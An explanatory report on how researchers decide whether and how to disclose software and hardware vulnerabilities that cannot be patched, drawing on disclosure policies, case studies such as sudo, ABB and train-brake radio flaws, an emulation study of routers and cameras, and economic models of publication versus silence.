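# Disclosing vulnerabilities that cannot be patched

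## What a patch does in ordinary vulnerability disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security. Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about such a flaw in a product, usually its maker first and the public later. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The normal remedy is a patch, a change to the product that removes the vulnerability. A mitigation lowers the risk but leaves the vulnerability in place, as when a factory takes a vulnerable machine off the internet.

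Most disclosure customs depend on a patch being available. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the maker writes the patch, and the details come out once users can install it. Some flaws are never patched because they are in silicon, a protocol that many companies share, keys people already carry, ageing industrial equipment, or a product its maker no longer supports.

### One bug from report to installation

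Sudo is a program on Linux systems that lets a permitted user run commands as the superuser, or "root", the account with full control of the machine. In June 2023 a new version changed how sudo handled a rarely used option. The change let anyone with an ordinary account on the machine become root, even if the administrator had given them no sudo rights. The flaw went unreported for almost two years. Mirch, a researcher at the security company Stratascale, discovered it, and *Vulnerability advisory* (Mirch, 2025) describes the flaw and logs the correspondence that followed.

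On 1 April 2025 Mirch wrote privately to Todd Miller, who maintains sudo. Miller acknowledged the report two days later, after a reminder. On 8 April MITRE, the non-profit that runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gave the flaw its CVE identifier, CVE-2025-32463. By then Miller had gained time to work undisturbed, and Mirch had a dated claim to the discovery. Users had nothing they could act on yet, but no new attackers had learned of the flaw.

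Mirch asked for news on 23 April, 6 May, 16 May and 4 June before Miller proposed a patch on 9 June. Mirch tested it the next day and suggested a timetable for publication. On 23 June the patch went to a mailing list for the makers of Linux distributions, who package sudo for most of its users. They had a week to prepare updates before the vulnerability became public.

Miller (2025) published *CVE-2025-32463* on 30 June, 90 days after the first report, listing the affected versions, naming the version that fixed the bug and thanking the finder. The same day, Stratascale published an advisory containing a working exploit and the log entries and configuration rules that administrators should look for. It told them to install the new version because no workaround existed. These details helped attackers, but they also helped every administrator, who could respond by installing the update.

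Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, pointed out that a flaw is fixed for a user only when the update is running on that user's device. The delay until then is the "patch gap". Part of it arises upstream, when one company has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet passed it on. On 29 September 2025, 91 days after the sudo patch came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the bug to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack. The attacks could work only on machines without the June update. Exploits had been public since July, but SecurityWeek found no earlier reports of attacks. It noted that federal agencies now had three weeks to deal with the flaw.

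### Embargoes and deadlines

The sudo case is an example of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the maker or a coordinator privately and publishes later, by agreement or at a deadline. A coordinator is a go-between who helps when a finder cannot get an answer or when many makers share one flaw. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information and who else to tell, which the participants keep asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Users then learn of the danger immediately, but the maker and the attackers start work on the same day.

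The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo, and it has drawbacks. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and its Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. Attackers may find the same flaw on their own (independent rediscovery), and each additional person who knows the secret can leak it.

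Organisations disagree about how widely to share a vulnerability report before it is made public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* extends sharing to anyone trusted who can contribute to the solution, and sometimes to operators of critical infrastructure whose sites are at risk. Project Zero (2019) declines by default to share reports with anyone but the maker, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. There is a strong case for this restriction when only the maker can write the patch, but the case is weaker when no patch is coming and only people other than the maker can act.

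Two conventions set when an embargo ends. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch or workaround existed. The rule allowed for exceptions and still stands. CERT/CC explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. It publishes flaws that have no fix because other people find the same flaws, and if no responsible channel will publish them, finders often feel they must go public themselves to force the maker to act.

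The 90-day convention comes from Project Zero. Before adopting it, the team's researchers had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, the team published the details after 90 days with or without a patch, though it could allow 14 more days for a fix that was nearly ready. By July 2025 the team had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them, about 4.5%, without a patch available to users. One maker's response time had improved by 40% over seven years, and another had doubled the frequency of its security updates.

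These figures compare two periods, and makers were also getting better at security for other reasons during those years. Project Zero also concedes that some makers put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported. Still, the change from many fixes taking "over six months" to one missed deadline in twenty-odd cases is hard to explain without the deadline.

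AI models that find vulnerabilities are now straining both conventions. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reported that Project Zero was finding several vulnerabilities a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and that attackers could identify a flaw from its patch almost immediately. On 13 November 2026 the team stopped giving users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it published details. In nearly every case it now publishes 90 days after reporting the vulnerability, and this period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

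Three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the AI company Anthropic cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. It did so because models can help write fixes, and because a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Only the second reason applies to a flaw in a chip that has already left the factory, so the flaw stays secret for less time without being repaired any sooner.

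All three organisations allow more time for hard cases. CERT/CC extends its schedule when the remedy requires a change to a standard, and Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in a specification. Project Zero gave processor makers 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processor design. The extra time is only useful if a remedy is ready by the end of it.

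### Taking the patch away

The patch therefore serves two purposes. Before publication, the deadline is meant to get the maker to write it, and a maker who fears bad press can avoid the worst of it by doing so. On the day of publication, when attackers also learn of the vulnerability, users can protect themselves by installing the patch.

Project Zero argues that publishing unfixed flaws barely helps attackers in the short term, because such cases are few, a typical report covers only one link in the chain of flaws that a real attack needs, and a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. The last reason cannot hold for a flaw that nobody can patch. The point about chains may also fail, since the team observes that attackers who reuse published bugs prefer design flaws and others that take little extra work.

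Project Zero's rule for refusals also fits these cases badly. As of July 2025, if a maker could not or would not fix a bug, Project Zero published the details with the label "WontFix" and treated the matter as a non-security bug from then on. The rule is a sensible way to make companies assess reports carefully. A company that declines to repair a bug has in effect judged it harmless and can hardly object to open discussion of it, but a company that is unable to repair the bug has not made that judgement.

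Two flaws in robot software from the engineering company ABB show the difference in practice. Both were buffer overflows, a common error in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold, and an attacker could exploit both over a network. A researcher, Luigi Auriemma, found one of them, and ABB received the report on 10 October 2011. ABB had a patch ready, and the timeline on Bugtraq (2012), a security mailing list, dates the coordinated release to 22 February 2012, 135 days after ABB received the report. ICS-CERT, then the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, published its advisory, *ICSA-12-059-01—ABB Robot Communications Runtime Buffer Overflow Vulnerability* (2012), on 28 February.

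Five weeks later, ICS-CERT published *ICSA-12-095-01—ABB Multiple Components Buffer Overflow* (2012), about a flaw that Terry McCorkle and Billy Rios had found. ABB did not intend to patch it because the products were close to their end of life, the point after which a maker no longer issues security updates. Three of those products, WebWare Server, WebWare SDK and the Interlink Module, had also been on the February list, so ABB had just repaired one overflow in them and was leaving another unpatched. Most likely, the February flaw also affected newer ABB software, which made a patch worth writing, while everything on the April list was a legacy product.

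In April, ICS-CERT gave the owners much the same general advice as in February: keep control systems off the internet, put them behind firewalls, and use secure methods for remote access. The February advice accompanied a patch and specified which network port the firewall rules should cover. In April the owners had no patch to install, and ICS-CERT added only a pointer to ABB's existing documentation and its local service offices. Publication was still of some use because it told the owners they had a problem, but it could no longer pressure ABB into releasing a patch, which ABB had already refused to do.

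Without a patch, several groups can still act, but they need different information. To isolate or replace a machine, a factory owner needs the product's name, the affected versions and the connection to cut, but not an exploit. A network operator who wants to filter out attacks has to know what an attack looks like, which is closer to what an attacker wants to know. Buyers and regulators can put pressure on the maker, but they may first want proof that the danger is real.

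### Forever-days

A forever-day is a publicly known vulnerability that will never be patched. The name is a play on "zero day", a vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has issued a patch. It reached a wider public in the weeks after the second ABB advisory. Threatpost's *No Patch Coming for Newly Announced Vulnerabilities in ABB Legacy Products* covered ABB's refusal to patch. On 10 April 2012 Boing Boing (2012) repeated the phrase "forever-day bugs" from an article on the technology site Ars Technica, and on 17 April Schneier (2012) quoted the same article in *Forever-Day Bugs*. Ars Technica also mentioned an older name, "iDays", short for "infinite days".

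That name came from Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems. In January 2009, responding to a conference paper on estimating the number of zero-days in such systems, Langner argued that zero-days were the wrong thing to worry about. An iDay was a vulnerability "that won't get fixed, even if publicly known". It might be a bug in an obsolete product or in one whose maker had gone out of business, or it might be a design feature, such as a protocol through which field devices accept commands without checking who sent them. While a zero-day works against some versions of a product until somebody fixes it, an iDay works against the whole product line for as long as the equipment stays in service, so a serious attacker would have little reason to look for anything else.

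The 2012 coverage was mostly about makers who decline to patch, while Langner's term, "iDay", also covered makers who no longer exist and products that work as their designers intended. Langner added that an exploitable design feature stops being an iDay if the maker decides to fix it, a qualification that the word "forever" obscures. Some forever-days are permanent for physical reasons, and others only because of a business decision that somebody may be able to reverse.

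Vulnerabilities that cannot be patched turn up in very different places. Companies stop supporting products that customers keep using for years. Mobile networks rely on shared standards such as GSM and SS7, which no single company can change. Flaws in processors and memory chips can lie in the hardware itself, where software can at best work around them. Broken keys, certificates, smart cards and the radio chips in car keys stay broken until somebody replaces them. Many industrial controllers are insecure by design, meaning that their normal functions let anyone who reaches them take control. In 2012, the researchers of Project Basecamp released attack tools for several of these controllers to push owners and manufacturers to act. The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs and cannot be changed after manufacture, so Apple could not patch iPhones already sold when a researcher published the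 checkm8 exploit in 2019. Cheap consumer devices such as cameras and routers often reach buyers with no practical way to update them. When a developer releases an AI model with open weights, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and the developer cannot correct the copies other people already hold.

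## Establishing why a flaw cannot be patched and what it affects

The reason a flaw stays unpatched determines who can still do something about it. Five questions, taken in order, separate the cases:

1. Is the faulty part rewritable?
2. Does anyone hold the source code and the signing keys?
3. Can an update reach the device?
4. Would a fix break compatibility with other equipment?
5. Is the maker unable to fix the flaw, or unwilling?

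### Working through the questions

A boot ROM is the clearest example of a part that cannot be rewritten. According to MITRE's *CWE-1310*, an entry in a public list of common weaknesses, some designs allow small corrections through hardware fuses, which are one-time switches that a maker can set after manufacture. The fuses have room for only a few short patches, and they cannot correct parts of the code that checks whether a patch is genuine. When a flaw is fixed in the silicon, the chip maker can correct the next batch, software companies can sometimes work around the fault, and owners can replace the device.

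A secret can be just as permanent. MITRE's *CWE-1329*, which covers components that cannot be updated, gives the example of a cryptographic key built into a chip. If the key leaks, the owner can get a new one only by replacing the device. The software around such a deployed secret may have no bug to repair. Whoever issued the key can issue new hardware. Operators of systems that accept the key can stop trusting it, but this locks out everyone who still has the old one.

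If the faulty part is rewritable, someone has to write the patch and get the device to accept it. Writing it normally takes the source code, and installing it often takes a signing key, because many devices accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. Both can disappear when a company closes, leaving the product abandoned. A finder should then look for whoever bought the company's assets.

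Missing source code makes a patch harder to write but does not rule one out. In November 2017 Microsoft repaired Equation Editor, an Office component that, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Manually Patched Office Component*, had not changed since November 2000. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, concluded that Microsoft's engineers had edited the finished program by hand. They may have done so because the source code was lost, but that is a guess. Microsoft later dropped the component, and Kolsek's team at 0patch, which sells such repairs, wrote its own patches for it. *REFN* (2025), a paper on blocking attacks against known flaws, is therefore wrong to treat closed source as a bar to patches from outsiders. Signature checks are often a harder obstacle, because a locked device will reject an outsider's unsigned patch even though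 a PC owner could choose to install one.

Outsiders' work is also getting easier. Humphries, in *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, used AI to recover two versions of the encrypted, undocumented protocol that manages Apple's AirPort devices, and built compatible software. Humphries points out that a maker can end support without blocking replacement software, so others could still write updates.

A finished patch also needs a way to reach the device. CERT/CC's *Other Roles and Variations* puts cloud services, where a provider can sometimes update every system within minutes, at one extreme and connected devices that somebody has to visit in person at the other. Makers of the cheapest devices may have no way to deliver updates and nobody to write them. On Android phones, a fix may have to pass from the developer of a software library to Google, then to the phone maker and the network carrier,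 and any of them can delay it. The finder needs to know where delivery fails, because the company responsible for that step may be the only one that can help.

Sometimes a patch exists, but the owner cannot stop the machine to install it. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) reviews research on why organisations leave patches uninstalled. Patching often requires downtime, and security teams also avoid patching because they are short of staff or because patches can cause new faults. When equipment cannot be taken offline, the owner decides what to do, and can isolate the machine now and install the patch at the next planned shutdown. A hospital or factory may have few such shutdowns, so the flaw can last for years.

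The fourth question matters when equipment from several makers has to work together. On American freight trains, a device on the last wagon reports by radio to a unit in the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. The radio protocol cannot reliably check who sent the command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns that an attacker could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. If one manufacturer added a check to its own devices, they would ignore commands from locomotives fitted with another maker's unit. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix and offers no countermeasures of its own. This is a shared-protocol case, in which a standards committee of the Association of American Railroads (AAR) can change the protocol.

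The same case shows why the last question, whether a party is unable or unwilling to fix the flaw, should be asked of each party separately. No single manufacturer could fix the protocol, but the AAR could have started replacing it much earlier. Neil Smith, one of the finders, said in SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* that somebody first reported the weakness to the AAR in 2005. Smith found it again in 2012, and the AAR wanted proof on real trains, which would have been dangerous to provide. Eric Reuter found it independently and presented it at a conference in 2018. CISA published its advisory in July 2025, and the industry expected to begin upgrading about 70,000 devices in 2026. A CISA official defended the pace by saying that an attack would require access to the tracks, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. Smith said the equipment would cost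 under $500 and work from a long way off.

When a maker is unwilling to patch a flaw, the reason is usually commercial. Bradley and Barrera's *Escaping Vendor Mortality* describes makers of connected devices who put new products ahead of support for old ones. Such a maker still has the code and the keys, so it may agree to release a patch under outside pressure. A finder who hears that no patch is coming should ask for a written explanation of exactly what prevents one.

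### Listing the affected products

Owners also need to know whether their devices have the flaw. A finder typically starts with a few devices, but the flaw is in a component, which may be a chip, a protocol, a software library, or code that a maker copied from one model to the next. The list of affected products should therefore start with the component and include every product that contains it. For software, researchers can search the firmware, the software built into a device, for the same code. *AutoFirm* (2024) automated this search for reused libraries. In 6,901 firmware images, which are complete copies of particular firmware releases, it identified 18,285 library versions, 11,342 of which had known vulnerabilities. A match shows that the code is present but not that an attacker can reach it, so running an exploit gives stronger evidence.

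Manufacturers' lists of affected products are often incomplete or vague. CERT/CC noted that a Netgear notice about one router flaw named eleven models but not the affected firmware versions. CISA revised its list for the train protocol over ten weeks. It removed Hitachi, then added another manufacturer, DPS Electronics, and only in September 2025 named individual devices from all three remaining companies. The machine-readable copy describes ten devices but marks only the protocol as affected, so a railway that automatically checks its inventory against that file could miss affected devices.

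A model left off the list of affected products may also be less likely to get a patch. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021) checked six vulnerabilities and found 97 vulnerable models, of which the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed only 16. Makers had successfully patched 11 of the 16 listed models (69%) and 17 of the other 81 (21%). The listing may not have caused the difference, since makers may be more willing to acknowledge models they already intend to patch.

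### Testing old exploits on 566 routers and cameras

*Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026) provides the best measurement of the gap between the devices a flaw affects and those the makers acknowledge. The team ran 54 exploits for publicly known flaws against firmware from routers and cameras, then compared the results with the makers' acknowledgements. They took 26 of the exploits from a public collection and wrote the other 28 from published information on flaws disclosed between 2019 and 2025.

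Buying hundreds of devices would have cost too much, so the team used emulation, running each device's firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the original hardware. Their tool, Greenhouse, runs only the programs and files behind one service, such as the web page where an owner changes the settings. Of the 9,156 firmware images the team collected from eight makers, Greenhouse could run 3,569, covering 566 devices.

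The team ran every exploit against every image and counted a hit if the exploit executed a command, the program crashed with a memory error, or the service stopped responding. Successful commands were good evidence by themselves, but crashes were not, because badly emulated firmware also crashes. The team inspected the 50 images with the most hits and threw out 27 as faulty emulations. For the remaining crashes, a script compared a record of what each program was doing just before it failed with the same record from a device known to have the flaw, and discarded poor matches.

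This filtering cut 990 candidate pairs of device and exploit to 467. In 422 of them, the maker had never disclosed that the device was vulnerable to that exploit. These 422 pairs involved 290 models, and for 181 of them at least one exploit still worked on the latest firmware. Using ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices, the team estimated that about 1.04 million devices of those 181 models were online (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.24 million). About 250,000 devices matched the flaws that makers had disclosed.

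Some of the 422 pairs are probably wrong. The researchers checked a random sample of 60 by hand and confirmed 47, or 78%, although the paper reports 81.7%. At 78%, about 330 of the 422 would be correct. Of the 13 failures, four did not reproduce and nine were crashes in unrelated code, so those devices had a different flaw from the one being tested.

Other errors make the count too low. More than half of the collected firmware would not run, and an exploit that works on the real device can fail in emulation because of a small difference between the two. ZoomEye also misses most home equipment that is not directly visible from the internet. Tay and colleagues call their result a lower bound for these reasons. That is fair for the ecosystem as a whole, since they tested only 54 exploits, but they reached the figure of 1.04 million by matching model names, without testing those devices. The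 sample also includes only Linux-based routers and cameras, so the proportions may not hold for other devices, such as medical equipment.

End-of-life policies explain only part of the gap. Of the 312 models that failed at least one test, 139 still had support when the exploit became public, and 109 of those remain undisclosed and unpatched. Copied code explains some of the rest. A flaw published in 2024 for one Asus router, the RT-AC68U, was also present in the RT-AC58U, which kept receiving firmware updates until December of that year. In the two routers' web-server programs, 60% of the functions, including the one with the flaw, shared more than 95% of their code. A patch for the older router could probably have protected the newer one too.

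A manufacturer can also announce a patch that owners cannot get. D-Link announced a corrected firmware version for its DCS-5009L camera in 2019, but the researchers could not find it anywhere, including on D-Link's website. The newest version they found was still vulnerable.

### One Netgear flaw and fifteen devices

The team traced one vulnerability, CVE-2017-6334, from report to patch. It lets someone who can log in to a Netgear router run commands on it. The finder reported it in four versions of one model, the DGN2200. Netgear agreed that version 1 was vulnerable, said two others were not, and said that version 2 did not exist. Netgear then found six more vulnerable devices in its own checks. Emulation revealed another five that neither the finder nor Netgear had mentioned, bringing the total to 15.

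| Devices | How they came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finder reported it and Netgear confirmed it | Patched |
| 6 | Netgear found them | No patch, because Netgear considered them end of life |
| 2 | Finder reported them | Netgear declared them not vulnerable |
| 1 | Finder reported it | Netgear said it did not exist |
| 5 | Emulation found them | Never mentioned, never patched |

Netgear patched one device out of 15. The team could not test the three disputed devices, so their inclusion relies only on the finder's claim. Without them, Netgear patched one device out of 12 and left 11 vulnerable.

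An owner who checked the official databases would have learned even less. NVD's *CVE-2017-6334* lists versions 1 to 4 of the DGN2200, so it includes the three devices that Netgear disputed but omits the six that Netgear confirmed and the five that emulation found. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in March 2022, with the instruction that the product "should be disconnected if still in use", but again named only the DGN2200. Decoy systems run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, were still detecting attempts to exploit the flaw on 24 October 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2017-6334* (2017), which combines several sources.

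Attackers can try a published exploit on every router they find, and it will work on a vulnerable model whether or not these lists of affected models include it. A patch that installs itself protects even owners who never read security notices. Without a patch, owners have to learn of the danger and then act, so those whose vulnerable model is missing from the list are exposed to a public exploit with no warning.

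On 16 June 2025, a public vulnerability database listed a flaw in D-Link's DIR-632 router and linked to a working exploit. By 30 September, D-Link had published neither a notice nor a patch, and the exploit still worked on the latest firmware. ZoomEye showed more than 150,000 of these routers online. Few home users check vulnerability databases, so most owners had probably not heard about the flaw.

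Tay and colleagues argue for neither secrecy nor full disclosure of such flaws. A finder can at least make the list less misleading by naming the shared component, separating the models that passed a test from those that nobody tested, and warning that a model missing from the list may still be vulnerable.

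## Weighing publication against silence

A finder who knows why no patch is coming, and roughly which products have the flaw, still has to decide whether to publish. Owners and attackers would both learn of the flaw from publication, but if the finder stays silent, neither will know about it until an attacker discovers it independently. Lawyers and economists have modelled this choice since the early 2000s, mostly for flaws that the maker can fix.

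### What the theories assume about the maker

Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while military planners say loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, law professor Peter Swire (2004) traced the contradiction between these clichés to different assumptions. In the open-source view, attackers learn little from disclosure that they could not discover anyway, while defenders learn a lot and fix what they find. In the military view, disclosure mostly helps the enemy.

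Swire's model ranks factors as high or low without putting numbers on them, as the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) noted in an admiring review. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. L is high for most of the products discussed here, because anyone can buy a router or a phone and experiment on it at home for months. Secrecy therefore gives these products little protection, as the open-source camp would expect. But that camp also expects defenders to fix the flaws they read about, and here they cannot, so the value of publishing depends on what owners can do without a patch.

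Eric Rescorla, a network security engineer, put the choice into a formula. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper that circulated in 2004 and reached a journal in 2005, imagined a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw. If the researcher discloses it, attackers in general exploit it for a while, at a cost C_pub. If the researcher stays silent and no one else ever finds it, the cost is zero. If an attacker does find it, a few people exploit it privately, at a cost C_priv, until somebody notices and the public phase follows anyway. Writing p_r for the probability of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

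p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If a flaw has a 40% chance of being rediscovered, private attacks would have to do more than one and a half times the damage of public ones before disclosure did less harm than silence. Rescorla thought that unlikely, because fewer attackers know about a private flaw and some observers estimated that such secrets leaked within about a month.

To estimate p_r, Rescorla checked whether people found fewer vulnerabilities in a program as it aged. Four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed no statistically clear decline. If the supply of flaws is not shrinking, it must be very large, and two people are unlikely to find the same one. This inference assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. Rescorla acknowledges in the paper that if people found flaws in a fixed order, someone else would soon find one that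 a researcher withheld. Cramer (2004) raised a similar objection in *Paper announcement*, on a security mailing list. That June, Rescorla conceded that the extent of rediscovery was an open question, in reply to a programmer whose experience was that people keep finding the same bugs.

In Rescorla's formula, the maker affects C_pub, the cost of public attacks. Rescorla assumed that the fix and the disclosure arrive together, so this cost shrinks as owners install the fix. Without a patch, public attacks can continue until the devices are retired, so C_pub is higher and disclosure looks worse than it did in 2004. Rescorla also left out the pressure that disclosure puts on makers, for lack of good evidence that it worked. Project Zero's record with deadlines has since provided some evidence that it does.

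The third theory is about pressure on the maker to patch. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body such as CERT/CC, which sets the protected period before disclosure, and a maker, which decides when to release its patch. The maker bears only part of its customers' losses, so it patches later than would be best for everyone, and a shorter period can make it patch sooner. This result still applies when a maker can patch but is unwilling to. When the flaw is in silicon, no deadline can bring a repair forward, so the best time to publish depends on when owners and other defenders can act.

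*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a later model of makers, users and a hacker, also treats disclosure and the release of an update as one event. It concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for new flaws easily. The same reasoning applies when there is no update, because secrecy protects owners only while the flaw is hard to find.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

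The best-known estimate of how often outsiders find privately held flaws comes from a 2017 study by RAND, an American think tank, of a private stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities covering 2002 to 2016. RAND found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the stockpiled flaws per year and that a flaw stayed private for 6.9 years on average (Herr and Ablon, 2017, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*). The share discovered depends heavily on the period, with CyberScoop reporting 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

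These numbers are an imperfect guide for a finder. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the stockpile was small and perhaps unusual, and that RAND counted how often the flaws in it became public. The count is too low because it misses attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. But many of the people who made the flaws public were presumably defenders, so the count may also overstate how often attackers found them. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) adds that RAND attributed the low overlap partly to the two sides looking for different flaws with different techniques. The figure is best treated as historical, because it comes from a time when people did nearly all the searching.

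### A worked comparison

The following model is this report's own illustration. It leaves the maker out entirely and has four quantities:

- d is the yearly rate at which owners retire devices anyway. A device lasts 1/d years on average, so d is 0.05 for an industrial controller that lasts 20 years and 0.25 for a phone that lasts four.
- m is the extra yearly rate at which owners defend or retire devices because of publication.
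- r is the yearly rate at which attackers find the flaw unaided.
- k is how many times worse the harm to an exposed device is once everyone knows, compared with the harm from attackers who found the flaw privately.

After publication, every device is exposed from the first day and stays exposed for 1/(d+m) years on average. Expected harm is proportional to k/(d+m).

If the flaw is kept secret, the chance that attackers find it before a given device retires is r/(d+r), where r is the yearly rate at which attackers find the flaw and d is the yearly rate at which devices retire. If they do find it first, that device stays exposed for another 1/d years on average, because the model gives old and new devices the same chance of retirement each year. Expected harm is proportional to the product of these two quantities, r/(d(d+r)).

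Publication therefore does less harm when

m > k·d(d+r)/r − d

and when k is 1, the right-hand side reduces to d²/r. The table gives the value that m has to exceed, first with RAND's 5.7% as the rediscovery rate and then with a much higher one.

| Rediscovery rate and harm multiplier | Controller, 20 years | Phone, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.057, k = 1 | 0.044 | 1.10 |
| r = 0.057, k = 3 | 0.23 | 3.79 |
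| r = 0.5, k = 1 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| r = 0.5, k = 3 | 0.115 | 0.875 |

At the RAND rate, attackers have a 53% chance of finding the flaw during a controller's life but only a 19% chance during a phone's. Most phones would be out of use before anyone attacked them, so publication is justified only if it protects a great many phones. The required m of 1.10 would take two-thirds of them out of danger within a year, on top of ordinary replacement. For controllers, the required m is only 0.044, or about 4% a year.

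That 4% understates the task, because the extra retirements have to continue every year. Owners who act probably do so soon after the announcement, and the rest never do. If the whole response came on the first day (k = 1), publication would have to reach 47% of controllers or 81% of phones. A bare database entry, like the one for D-Link's DIR-632 router, would probably reach far fewer.

The harm multiplier matters as much as the lifetime. If harm triples once the flaw is public, the controller threshold rises from 0.044 to 0.23, or about a fifth of the remaining machines each year. Even if attackers are sure to find the flaw anyway, that alone justifies publishing only if publication makes the attacks no worse. Otherwise, however fast they would find it unaided, m must exceed (k − 1)d, which for k = 3 is 0.10 for controllers and 0.50 for phones.

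### When owners notice the attacks

The weakest assumption is that owners never react if the flaw is not published. In the model, attackers who find the flaw privately use it undetected until the last device is retired. Rescorla instead assumed that private attacks soon expose the flaw.

Suppose that attacks reveal the flaw after 1/s years on average, and that owners then respond just as they would have responded to publication. With k at 1, the threshold becomes d(d+s)/r. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a finding that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. That makes s about 1.17 and raises the controller threshold from 0.044 to 1.07, so publication would have to protect two-thirds of the machines in the first year. With Rescorla's one month, the threshold would be above 10, which no warning could achieve.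 If the first attack revealed everything at once, silence would always be better in this model, because silence would only postpone the public phase while some devices retired.

The case for publishing therefore depends heavily on whether victims can detect attacks. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, objected to Swire's comparison of physical and computer security because people notice a stolen chair but often miss a break-in on their computer. The 312-day average has the same problem, since it includes only attacks that somebody eventually noticed. Silence does more harm with home routers, which keep few records and have no one to read them, than with a bank's servers, which are better watched.

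Other simplifications matter too, and they do not all push the same way:

- A constant r fits RAND's own data poorly. The 14-year figure implies about 0.036 a year, which would raise the controller threshold from 0.044 to about 0.07. RAND's stockpile also consisted of software flaws, and flaws in chips or radio protocols may behave differently.
- A constant k exaggerates the harm from publication if attackers lose interest. Rescorla cites earlier work in which the total number of exploits grew roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure, so new ones became rarer.
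- Attackers with a private flaw tend to choose valuable targets. A power station may face much the same danger before and after publication, while a household faces almost none until everyone knows.
- The model counts only devices already in use. Silence lets the maker go on selling vulnerable ones, and publication may stop people buying them.

Anyone can get the answer they prefer from these models by choosing the inputs. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* models competing researchers and attackers to address a different question, but it has the same problem. Its result changes from "hurts" to "helps" when the attackers' assumed gain is lowered to a plausible level. The models are more useful for showing which facts to look for. For an unpatchable flaw, those are the remaining life of the devices, the likely response of their owners, the chance of detecting attacks and the rate of rediscovery.

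### AI and the rate of rediscovery

The rediscovery rate is changing fastest. In a post that Willison (2026) republished on 3 April, Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said that two people now reported the same bug every day, possibly having found it with different tools, and that this had never happened before.

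Other maintainers described the same thing that spring. Lang (2026), writing from Red Hat in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reported that independent groups using AI were sending in the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) saw duplicate reports in the few days it took to merge a kernel fix. Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. If that were the share over one year, r would be about 0.4, seven times the RAND figure. However, Bagnall gave no period, and the people sending reports to maintainers are not attackers. The table's 0.5 is a plausible value for some software rather than a measurement.

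Anthropic's figures show how many flaws an AI model can now find. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners searched important software using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6%. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard, the candidates had grown to 37,966 and the reports to 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629.

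None of these numbers is a rediscovery rate, because Anthropic does not say how many of the flaws other people had also found. A correction in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) suggests some overlap. Three of November's totals were lower than October's, partly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate the company's own earlier ones.

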